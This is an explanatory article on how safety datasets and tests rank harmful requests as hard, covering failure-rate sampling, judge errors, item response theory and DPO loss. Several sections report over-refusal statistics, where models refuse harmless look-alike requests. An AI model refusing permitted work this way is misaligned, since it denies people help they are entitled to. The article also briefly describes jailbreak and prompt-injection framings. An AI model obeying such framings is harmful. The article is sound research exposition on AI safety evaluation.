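# How alignment datasets decide which harmful requests count as hard

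## What does it mean to call a harmful request hard?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from internet text that includes advice on fraud, break-ins and poisons. Developers therefore train them further on safety datasets, which are collections of requests, many of them harmful, with responses and labels that show which answers are acceptable. Developers also use similar collections to test the finished model. A request is harmful if a full answer would break a stated safety policy, such as a developer's rules on weapons, self-harm or illegal drugs. Dataset builders often sort harmful requests into easy and hard ones, which affects what a model is trained and tested on. But "hard" has at least four meanings in this work, and a request can be hard in one sense and easy in the others.

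### What a safety dataset contains

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) is a large public dataset for research on safety training. It contains 44,600 requests, more than three quarters of them written by language models, and 265,000 question-answer pairs, each made up of a request and one response. Annotators marked every pair as safe or unsafe and assigned the unsafe ones to 19 harm categories, from animal abuse to cybercrime. When annotators worked alone, their labels stayed inconsistent even after extensive training, so the team gave them draft verdicts from the model GPT-4.

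The dataset also has 166,800 preference pairs, each with one request and two responses, one marked as preferred (the chosen response) and the other as rejected. In one pair, a user whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response recommends a go-between and a disguised payment. The other explains that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Annotators ranked the second response higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They judged these qualities separately because a response can help the user but harm somebody else.

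Developers use this material to train models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to reproduce a safe response to each request. In preference training, developers often first train a second model, called a reward model, to score the chosen response in each pair higher than the rejected one. They then train the language model to write responses that score well.

A test needs requests and a judge, meaning a person or model that labels each response as harmful or safe. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes a test with harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The main result is the share of requests on which the response did not facilitate the harm, which depends on how strict the judge is. In one case, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but then described how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately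 grades conservatively, and it counted such responses against the model even when they discouraged drug use.

A safety classifier, or guard model, flags harmful requests or responses. Developers can add one to a chatbot to block what it flags, and researchers can use one to judge whether responses are harmful. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) labelled each response by majority vote among three guard models to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks.

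### Four meanings of "hard"

A request is *hard to answer safely* for a model when the model often responds to it harmfully, so the same request can be hard for one model and easy for another. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example "How can I get into my neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password?" One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another begins to list steps. Such differences were common when Mishra and colleagues put about 6,000 prompts to seven openly downloadable models. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts. Exactly one model did so on 159 of those, and all seven did on only 18.

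A request is *hard to label* when people disagree about it. The Wi-Fi question looks easy to label because "neighbor's" and "without the password" make an innocent reading unlikely, though a guest who has permission and has lost the password might ask the same thing. People are more likely to disagree about the responses. If a model refuses and then explains, as a warning, why some home routers are easy to break into, some raters would call that safe and others would not. Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 prompt-response pairs, and one marked 161 as harmful while the other marked 103.

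In a training run, a hard example is one that is *hard to learn*. In preference training, the Wi-Fi question comes with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. If the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is a list of steps, a model can easily tell them apart. If both responses refuse and one merely adds a suggestion to call the internet provider, they differ much less, and the pair may be hard even though the request is the same. Researchers can detect such pairs by their validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the preference in a pair it was not trained on. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on pairs with high validation loss lowered win rate, the share of comparisons that a model's responses win, by 9.4%. That result comes from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, not from safety data.

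Finally, a request can be *hard to detect*, when a safety classifier misses it or has low confidence in its label. The Wi-Fi question's aim is explicit, so a competent classifier should flag it. Predicting whether a particular chatbot will respond harmfully is much harder. Mishra and colleagues tested the guard model WildGuard on this second task without further training. When WildGuard was given only the prompt, 6% of the interactions it flagged were harmful; when it was also given the response, 50% were. The eleven-word Wi-Fi question can therefore be easy to recognise as harmful and easy for people to label, but still hard for a given model to answer safely.

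### What each measure scores

A difficulty measure is any rule or score that ranks requests or preference pairs from easy to hard. Five are in common use, and they do not all rank the same kind of object.

| Difficulty measure | What receives the score | What else the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate: the share of a model's sampled responses that a judge labels harmful | A request together with one model | The judge |
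| Training loss and reward margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) | A preference pair | The model that does the scoring |
| Annotator disagreement: the spread of labels from several raters | A request alone, or a request with one response | The raters and their instructions |
| Classifier uncertainty | A request alone, or a request with one response | The classifier |
| Attack sophistication: how elaborately the wording disguises the aim | A request alone | The scheme for grading disguises |

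Two measures of difficulty can be compared only if they rank the same things. Failure rate and attack sophistication both give one number per request for a given model, so they are easy to compare. Reward margin is measured for each preference pair, and PKU-SafeRLHF has nearly four pairs for every request, so a single request can have four different margins. Comparing margins with failure rates therefore requires choosing one summary for each request, such as the average or the narrowest margin, and that choice may change the ranking.

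Mixing up prompt labels and response labels can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. Mishra and colleagues compared each prompt's label in its source dataset with a judge's label for each model's response. The two matched on 50.46% of nearly 42,000 pairs, about what coin flips would give. Part of the gap is real, because most prompts labelled malicious drew safe responses. But about five in six of those malicious labels marked prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions and need not ask for anything harmful. The two sets of labels therefore differed in what they counted as bad, as well as in whether they described prompts or responses, so the low match rate overstates how poorly a label for harmful content would predict harmful responses.

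### Difficulty and severity

Severity is a separate scale that measures how much damage would follow if somebody acted on the answer. Ji and colleagues define three levels. Minor harm is slight and legal, and the person affected can deal with it alone. Moderate harm may seriously injure or even kill individuals, may break the law, and requires a government body or professionals to step in. Severe harm affects groups, with mass casualties or large economic or environmental losses, and recovery takes national or international resources. Of the unsafe question-answer pairs, 72.5% are moderate, 14% severe and 13.5% minor. Some categories lack a level, so copyright violation is never rated severe and human trafficking is never rated minor.

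The severity levels take some judgment to apply. Getting into a neighbor's Wi-Fi resembles the scheme's examples of minor cybercrime, which include stealing one person's information. But minor harm is supposed to be legal, and unauthorized access is often illegal, which would make it moderate. The severity label also applies to the request and response together. In the bribery example, the answer about a go-between is labeled moderate, while the answer recommending a lawyer has no severity label.

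A severe request is not necessarily a hard one. A one-line request for help in releasing a lethal virus in a city is as severe as the scale allows, but it should be easy in most of the four senses, because raters will agree about it, classifiers will catch the words, and a safety-trained model has every cue it needs to refuse. Data from Gupta and colleagues also suggests that plainly worded requests are easier to refuse. Before any extra training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful responses to 1.1% of the prompts in ClearHarm, a test set of unambiguously harmful requests, and to 11.5% of those in WildJailbreak, whose prompts wrap their aims in role-play and hypothetical scenes. ClearHarm selects for clarity rather than severity, so these figures are evidence only about plain wording, which the virus request also has.

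Detection does not get steadily easier or harder as severity increases, either. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier to assign the three severity levels and scored it with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The classifier scored 0.49 on minor harm, 0.81 on moderate and 0.67 on severe. Moderate examples were plentiful, which probably explains some of this pattern.

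### Harmless requests that look harmful

The question "I've lost the password to my own Wi-Fi. How do I get back in?" shares most of its vocabulary with the question about the neighbor. A model that declines to answer it is over-refusing, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Unlike a harmful request, a harmless look-alike is hard when a model tends to refuse it, because refusing is the mistake. A model that refused everything would handle every harmful request correctly but fail on every look-alike.

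*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.032) across 21 models between over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests that look harmful, and compliance with harmful requests. With so few models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation in either direction. But training a single model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse many more harmless ones. When Gupta and colleagues trained the 8B Llama model on only its hardest harmful requests, its harmful responses on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. Its refusals of harmless prompts in the same style rose from 22.4% to 83.8%, because it had largely learned to refuse the style.

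Whether a harmless request that looks harmful is hard depends on the model, as it does for harmful requests. On a set of biology research prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. Opus 4.7 also refused 91.7% of trials on the prompts classed as benign, although there were only twelve such prompts.

Wording can also affect how hard a request is, but a prompt designed to be hard may not be hard for the model being tested. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026), Anthropic built a harder benign test by adding elaborate justifications and academic framing to harmless questions. In one prompt, a medical student describes a hospital rotation, a supervisor and an upcoming presentation at length before asking which symptoms suggest chemical exposure. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the long preamble as a possible ruse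 and declined, while Opus 4.6 answered. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09% of the ordinary benign prompts and 8.50% of the harder ones. Opus 4.6's refusal rate fell from 0.68% to 0.04%, probably because the harder set was in English only and left out questions about explosives.

Safety classifiers also over-refuse. Claude Fable 5 switches to a less capable model when a classifier flags a biology question, and the classifier had been flagging ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. An update cut these biology-related switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A system can score well on refusing harmful requests and still refuse too many harmless ones, or the reverse, so developers now tend to report both errors. OpenAI does so in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), where the challenging requests come from real use and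 from people hired to attack the model.

### What hangs on the label

A difficulty score matters once somebody uses it to keep, weight, order or drop requests. Gupta and colleagues used one to keep, order and drop them. They started with 5,000 adversarial harmful requests and sampled 64 responses to each from the 8B Llama model. They dropped 2,607 requests on which the model never failed, since these offered no mistakes to correct, and 5 on which it always failed, since these offered no safe response to imitate. They ordered the remaining 2,388 from hardest to easiest and reported results after training on the top half. More than half of the original pool therefore played no part in training, based on one small model's behaviour and the classifications of three guard models. Weighting is less drastic because it keeps every request and counts the hard ones more.

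*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* supports the opposite policy, discarding the hardest examples because they damage training. The two policies do not contradict each other, since one ranks requests by a model's failures and the other ranks preference pairs by loss, but they can still conflict over a single request. If the target model tends to list steps for getting into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and the only preference pair for that request compares two near-identical refusals, a failure-rate ranking would put the request near the top of the training list, while a loss filter might well discard the pair.

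## How often do models fail on the request?

A researcher measures a model's failure rate on the question about the neighbor's Wi-Fi by sending the question to the model K times and having a judge label each response. If 16 of 64 responses list ways into the neighbor's network, the failure rate is 25%. Responses differ because chatbots choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the model draws words in proportion to the probabilities it computes. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely word, so repeated responses are much the same.

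### One model, 64 responses per request

Gupta and colleagues sampled their 64 responses per request at temperature 1. They also scored the same 5,000 requests on a second, smaller Llama model.

| Observed failure rate | Requests, Llama-3-8B | Requests, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never failed) | 2,607 | 2,504 |
| Above 0, below 5% | 741 | 700 |
| 5% to 10% | 502 | 465 |
| 10% to 20% | 339 | 360 |
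| 20% to 40% | 370 | 406 |
| 40% to 60% | 197 | 267 |
| 60% to 80% | 124 | 174 |
| 80% or more, but not always | 115 | 116 |
| 100% (always failed) | 5 | 8 |

Requests that are very hard in this sense are rare, even among disguised attacks. The 8B model failed at least 60% of the time on only 244 of the 5,000 requests, or about 5%. Most of the requests have failure rates at or near zero, where they are hard to distinguish from one another with a sample of 64.

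### How many responses are enough?

If a request has a true failure rate p and the responses are independent, the chance that all K responses are safe is (1 − p)^K. At a true failure rate of 5%, four responses will all be safe about 81% of the time, and 64 responses only about 4% of the time. Testing with four samples per request would therefore make most such requests look perfectly safe, while testing with 64 would catch nearly all of them.

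By the same formula, a request with no failures in 64 responses may still have a true failure rate of up to about 4.6%, since at that rate 64 responses would include no failures one time in twenty. This is the usual 95% bound, which is roughly 3 ÷ K. So Gupta and colleagues' 2,607 "never failed" requests are not all safe. A request with a true failure rate of 1% had a 53% chance of landing in that group.

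Requests with a few failures are also hard to rank precisely. One failure in 64 is compatible with a true rate from 0.04% to 8.4%. At a true rate of 9.4%, or six failures in 64, the typical sampling error is about 3.6 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues split their 8B pool into a harder and an easier half at that rate, so a second round of sampling would probably move many requests from one half to the other. It would hardly ever move a request from 80% to 10%, so the ranking is reliable for the requests that fail most often but imprecise near the middle.

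Most safety tests take one response per request. To measure how much this matters, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label (refuse, partly comply or comply). For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases, and the majority label of three responses matched it in 95.1%. Larsen recommends at least three responses per request for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about releasing a model.

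That advice works for finding out what a model usually does, but it works less well for scoring difficulty, because a majority label doesn't record how often the model fails. If a model complies once in 20 attempts, its failure rate is 5%, but its majority label is "refuse", the same label a single refusal would give.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a much larger K in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 undisguised harmful requests from each of five safety-trained models. With one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples, it failed at least once on 74.0%. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The order of the models also changed, with Llama-3.1-8B failing on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request,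 and on more after that. Whether a request counts as "has never failed" therefore depends partly on K, and the phrase means different things in datasets that use different values of K.

Drawing 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also worked out a shortcut called importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sample from the unsafe version, have the judge label each response, and count each harmful one at a discount:

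estimated failure rate = average of h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. A harmful response with a probability of one in 100 under the unsafe version and one in 100,000 under the original counts as 0.001 of a failure. The method used a tenth to a twentieth as many responses as plain sampling and gave about the same estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed commercial model.

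Such small rates matter because of scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the same quantity under the name elicitation probability. If a model answers n different requests once each, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 requests each fail one time in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, but a test of a few hundred of them would almost certainly find none. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk usually lies in the few requests with the highest failure rates, and that those top rates rise predictably as the set of requests grows. They used the ten highest rates in a set of 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000 requests, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. A small test set will usually lack the hardest requests that users will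 eventually send, even if testers measure the failure rate of each request in it very accurately.

### Does training on the hardest half help?

The practical reason to measure failure rates is that they show where a model needs training. Gupta and colleagues tested this by pairing each of the 2,388 requests they had kept for the 8B model with one of that model's own safe responses. They trained one copy of the model on the hardest half of these pairs and another on a random half, so the two copies differed only in which requests they had seen. They trained two more copies on the same halves mixed one-to-one with harmless requests written in the style of an attack. They then repeated the experiment with the 3B model and its own pool of requests.

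| Training set | 8B: harmful responses | 8B: look-alikes refused | 3B: harmful responses | 3B: look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half plus look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half plus look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

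Both columns come from WildJailbreak's held-out test prompts. Without look-alikes in the training set, the choice of requests made little difference. Training on either half reduced harmful responses to 1–3%, and the random half caused about as much over-refusal as the hardest half. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless requests raised refusals of look-alikes by only 10 points on the 8B model, so the attack data caused most of the over-refusal.

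With harmless look-alikes in the mix, the hardest half led to fewer harmful responses than the random half, by 2.8 points on the 8B model and 3.4 points on the 3B model. But it also led to more refusals of the look-alikes, by 19 and 14 points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that selecting for hardness shifts the trade-off toward safety and is not simply better. They tried only the one-to-one mix, so a random half with fewer look-alikes might reach the same balance without any scoring. However, a random half already contains about half of the hardest requests, so the comparison is a weak test of what selection can do.

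### Do different models fail on the same requests?

A failure rate measured on one model may not carry over to others. Mishra and colleagues tested seven models, each answering every prompt once, and the judge labelled 1,535 of the 41,944 responses (3.66%) harmful. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B, and bigger models were not consistently safer. The 509 prompts that drew any harmful response drew three on average. Of these prompts, 159 drew harmful responses from only one model and 18 from all seven.

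Because each model gave only one response per prompt, these counts can't quite show that difficulty is specific to each model. If all seven models had a 30% chance of failing on a prompt, all seven would fail about twice in 10,000 tries, and exactly one would fail 25% of the time. Luck alone could produce many of the 159 single failures and explain why all seven failed on so few prompts.

Comparing the model families gives better evidence. On 43 of the 509 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and none of the four Llama and Qwen models did. If all seven models had the same failure rate on any given prompt, chance would produce fewer than five such prompts on average, whatever those rates were. So some requests are hard for Gemma and easy for the others, probably because models in a family share training data and methods.

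The source datasets' labels poorly predicted which prompts would draw harmful responses. Their agreement with the response labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). About 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, mostly for prompt injection, but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any model.

### Separating the request from the model

The simplest way to measure a request's difficulty using several models is to count how many fail on it. But this count depends on which models are tested. If a researcher adds ten poorly trained models, every request looks harder, even though the requests haven't changed. Educational testing has the same problem, because an exam question looks easier in a class of strong students. Psychologists developed item response theory to deal with this.

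The theory treats models as test-takers and requests as test questions, or items. In the version that recent safety studies use, the probability that a model responds safely is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's *ability*, θ, is how safely it tends to respond. The request's *difficulty*, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The request's *discrimination*, a, measures how sharply that chance changes as ability passes b. A program estimates all three at once from a grid of results, with a row for each model, a column for each request, and a 1 wherever the response was safe.

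Suppose two requests both have a difficulty of 1, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second has a discrimination of 0.5. A model with ability 1 responds safely to each request half the time. A model with ability 0 responds safely to the first 12% of the time and to the second 38% of the time, so the first request is much better at telling the two models apart.

Item response theory puts a number on this, called Fisher information:

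I = a² × P × (1 − P)

| Model's ability | First request (a = 2): P | Information | Second request (a = 0.5): P | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The uncertainty in a model's estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so reducing it to 0.5 requires a total of 4. If the model's ability is 1, that takes four requests like the first or 64 like the second. If its ability is 3, the first request is hardly better than the second, because such a model almost always passes it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, for general tests of language models, that discrimination matters most when a question's difficulty is close to the model's ability. In adaptive testing, the program therefore chooses the most informative request for its current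 estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate after the response, and chooses again.

The safety studies fit the formula to a single result for each model on each request, so a P of 0.5 means that about half the models of that ability pass the request. P is easy to confuse with the failure rate from repeated sampling, but it could be 0.5 even if each model gave the same answer every time.

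### Two applications to safety tests

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. The other two cover truthfulness and health questions in which the harm depends on context.

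The team estimated one ability score per model on each benchmark, then tested how many underlying traits would explain the variation between models. One trait explained 47% of it, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team named these traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They are confident that there are at least two but less sure about the third, because different statistical criteria gave different answers.

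The clearest factor is how strictly a model refuses. Models that did well on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, also did well on the similar SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. Scores on both benchmarks correlated negatively with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* instead found a near-zero correlation across 21 models. The difference probably comes from the choice of models and prompts, because a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, even with 21 models. The study that found the negative correlations used 134 models in this analysis, so it is the better guide to models in general.

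These correlations compare models' abilities, not the difficulty of individual requests. If three models finish in the same order on two tests, the correlation between their abilities is high, but the tests may have no requests in common, and we can't tell from the order which requests caused the failures. Two judges could even rank all models identically on one test while disagreeing about which of its requests are hardest. To find out whether two difficulty measures agree, researchers have to score the same requests with both and compare the scores request by request.

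Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, asked how many items a tester needs. They fitted the formula to six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each. They then used adaptive testing on ten held-out models and compared the resulting ranking with the full benchmark's. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of 5,694 items were enough for a rank correlation of 0.91. On a set of attacks written by Anthropic's testers, it took 51 of 1,000. In the benchmarks where adaptive testing reached a correlation of 0.9, it used 80% to 99.9% fewer items.

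Choosing items adaptively did not always work better than choosing them at random, though. On HarmBench, 17 random items ranked the models as well as 17 adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random choice reached 0.9 with about 556 items, while adaptive testing had not reached it with 3,000. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptive items worked well for several of their benchmarks, but by 50 items, random choice predicted the full score at least as well on five of the eight.

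The meaning of item difficulty also depends on the scoring rule. One of Spagliardi and colleagues' benchmarks, the biology part of WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help somebody build a bioweapon, and a correct answer counts as unsafe. A "difficult" item there is one that most models answer correctly, and a model can score high on safety ability because it lacks the knowledge.

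### Requests on which all models agree

Both teams removed items on which all models had the same result. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed these and unanswered items, reducing their pool from 5,255 to 5,067. Spagliardi and colleagues removed items whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less. With 77 models, one differing result gives a variance of 0.013, so this rule removes only items on which every result was the same.

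The formula gives no usable difficulty score to the easiest and hardest requests, those that every model passes or every model fails. If every model passes a request, lowering its estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate has no lower limit. If every model fails, the estimate has no upper limit. The 2,607 and 5 requests that Gupta and colleagues excluded show the same problem within a single model, whose responses to each request were all alike. Removing such requests does not harm a ranking of models, but safety tests have other purposes too.

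Items with nearly unanimous results cause a milder form of the same problem. If a request perfectly separates the weaker models from the stronger ones, its estimated discrimination also grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this by fitting the formula to half of the models, picking the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items, and refitting it to the other half. Those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. With a statistical penalty on extreme values, the figure rose to 68%. So even with 192 test-takers, an item's parameters are rough estimates.

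### When the judge is wrong

All of these scores assume the judge's label is correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests that assumption with human labels for 6,642 responses that four open models gave to HarmBench requests under five kinds of attack. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437 (22%). (The paper reverses the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts and its description of the ratings fit this reading.) Four other judges, tested on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, did only slightly better than chance on average.

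This result covers only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it excludes plain refusals, which judges rarely get wrong. Mishra and colleagues checked their judge on 1,050 responses that included plain refusals. It agreed with two human raters 95.4% and 92.6% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. Both findings can hold because a judge can be right about nearly all responses and still be unreliable about the few it flags. Those errors affect the failure rate, which counts only flagged responses.

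The chance of at least one false alarm also rises as K grows. If a model never responds harmfully to a request, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, the chance of at least one flag in 64 responses is 47%. With 10,000 responses, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 gives a 63% chance. Angell and colleagues used the StrongREJECT judge, so their figure of 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is probably too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

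Gupta and colleagues' scores allow a rough check on judging errors. If the three-judge vote wrongly flagged all safe responses at the same rate, that rate could not be much above 1%, or far fewer than 2,607 requests would have had no flagged responses. Errors at that rate could account for many of the requests with one or two failures in 64, but not for those with a failure rate of 20% or more. Errors that cluster on particular requests are a more serious problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several HarmBench requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. A majority vote does not correct an error that the judges share. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses to a request before counting it as a failure, and scaling down success rates by the share of flags that people confirm.

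Even a single judge sometimes labels identical responses differently. Larsen looked at requests to which a model had given exactly the same response five times. The judge had given those five responses mixed labels on 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B, and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Scores that go out of date

A failure rate describes one version of a model, and further training can change it. After Gupta and colleagues trained the 8B model on its hardest requests, its harmful responses on WildJailbreak fell by about four fifths, so many of the scores that had guided the training no longer applied to the trained model. Even training the same model only on ordinary harmless requests raised its harmful responses on ClearHarm, the set of plainly worded requests, from 1.1% to 6.8%.

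Models behind commercial interfaces can change without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried one service twice, two months apart, and got different results on 33.6% of the items in TruthfulQA, against the 2.0% they expected from ordinary variation. That benchmark tests truthfulness and its judge is sensitive to small differences, so the figure for harmful requests might be lower. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request without trying to disguise it could change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

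Pooling many models makes difficulty scores go out of date more slowly, but doesn't prevent it. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty depends on the set of models tested and isn't an intrinsic property of the item. Every 2026 model may pass a request that only some 2024 models passed. Researchers can keep scores current by measuring again, but that takes a lot of work. For a pool the size of Gupta and colleagues', each new version of a model would have to generate 320,000 responses, and three judges would have to give 960,000 verdicts on them.

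## What do training loss and reward margin say about a request?

Training loss and reward margin, unlike failure rates, are scores for preference pairs. Most studies of these scores train models with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The older approach trains the language model on a reward model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the pairs.

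### From two responses to one number

The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the goal of the older approach. The model should write responses that earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to request x, the ideal model gives that response the probability

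π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β controls how closely the model must stay to it. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

A response therefore has a high implicit reward if the trained model is much more likely to write it than the reference model was. Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the request, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the implicit reward margin is

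m = β log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁻|x))

DPO assumes that a rater prefers the chosen response with probability σ(m), where σ is the same function as in item response theory. The loss on the pair is −log σ(m), and training lowers it.

Suppose β is 0.1, and the training example for the question about the neighbor's Wi-Fi pairs a preferred refusal with a rejected list of steps. Training raises the log probability of the refusal from −40 to −30 and lowers that of the list from −60 to −70. The reward margin is then 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 × (−10) = 2.

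| Margin m | Predicted chance that a rater prefers the chosen response, σ(m) | Loss, −log σ(m) | Training weight, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The loss always falls as the margin rises, so for one scoring model the two give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when researchers average over several models. One pair might have margins of +3 and −1 under two models while another has +1 under both. Their average margins are equal, but their average losses are 0.68 and 0.31.

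The last column shows how strongly each pair influences DPO training, as a share of the maximum. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence, and pairs that it ranks incorrectly have the most.

Before preference training, the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and every loss is 0.69. The scores can distinguish one request from another only after preference training, and studies differ in which trained model they use.

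### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* measures the difficulty of a pair in two ways. The first, the *learned step*, is the earliest training step after which the pair's margin stays above 0.4. At that margin, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the chosen response is 60%. The model never trains on the pairs it scores, so the learned step doesn't depend on when the model saw a pair.

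The study tracked 300 held-out pairs through 40 training runs, ten for each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned the pairs in much the same order each time, even when the training data changed. Failure rates seem less consistent across model families. But the 300 pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, and nobody has run the same test on harmful requests.

Finding a learned step requires checking every pair after every update, which is slow. *Validation loss* is a faster substitute. The researchers split the dataset in half at random, trained one model on each half, and computed each model's loss on the half it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. For each of the four models, the rank correlation between average learned step and average validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93. Both scores measure the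 same margin, one throughout training and the other at the end, so their close agreement is unsurprising. It justifies using the faster score in place of the slower one, but it can't show that either matches what people would call difficult.

The study then trained models on only the easiest pairs, a method called Selective DPO. It kept 50% of UltraFeedback and 60% of a smaller dataset, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. On both datasets, all four models did better without the hardest pairs. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions. The length-controlled rate corrects for automated judges' tendency to favour long responses.

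| Model and training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Mistral-7B, easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, all pairs | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, easiest half | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Models trained on the easy pairs in random order did about as well as models trained on them from easiest to hardest, so most of the gain came from leaving out the harder pairs.

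One possible explanation is that the hardest pairs have wrong labels. To test this, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs and trained Mistral-7B again. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label errors are not the main cause. That conclusion is reasonable, but a large minority of the labels could still be wrong, because swapping every pair improves the labels overall only if more than half were wrong. If a quarter were wrong, swapping would correct that quarter and corrupt the rest.

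The study's explanation is that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. It trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of the Argilla data, from easy to hard. It estimated that performance peaked at 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. A pair that is too hard for a small model can therefore be useful to a larger one, so a dataset builder who discards it for all models may discard too much.

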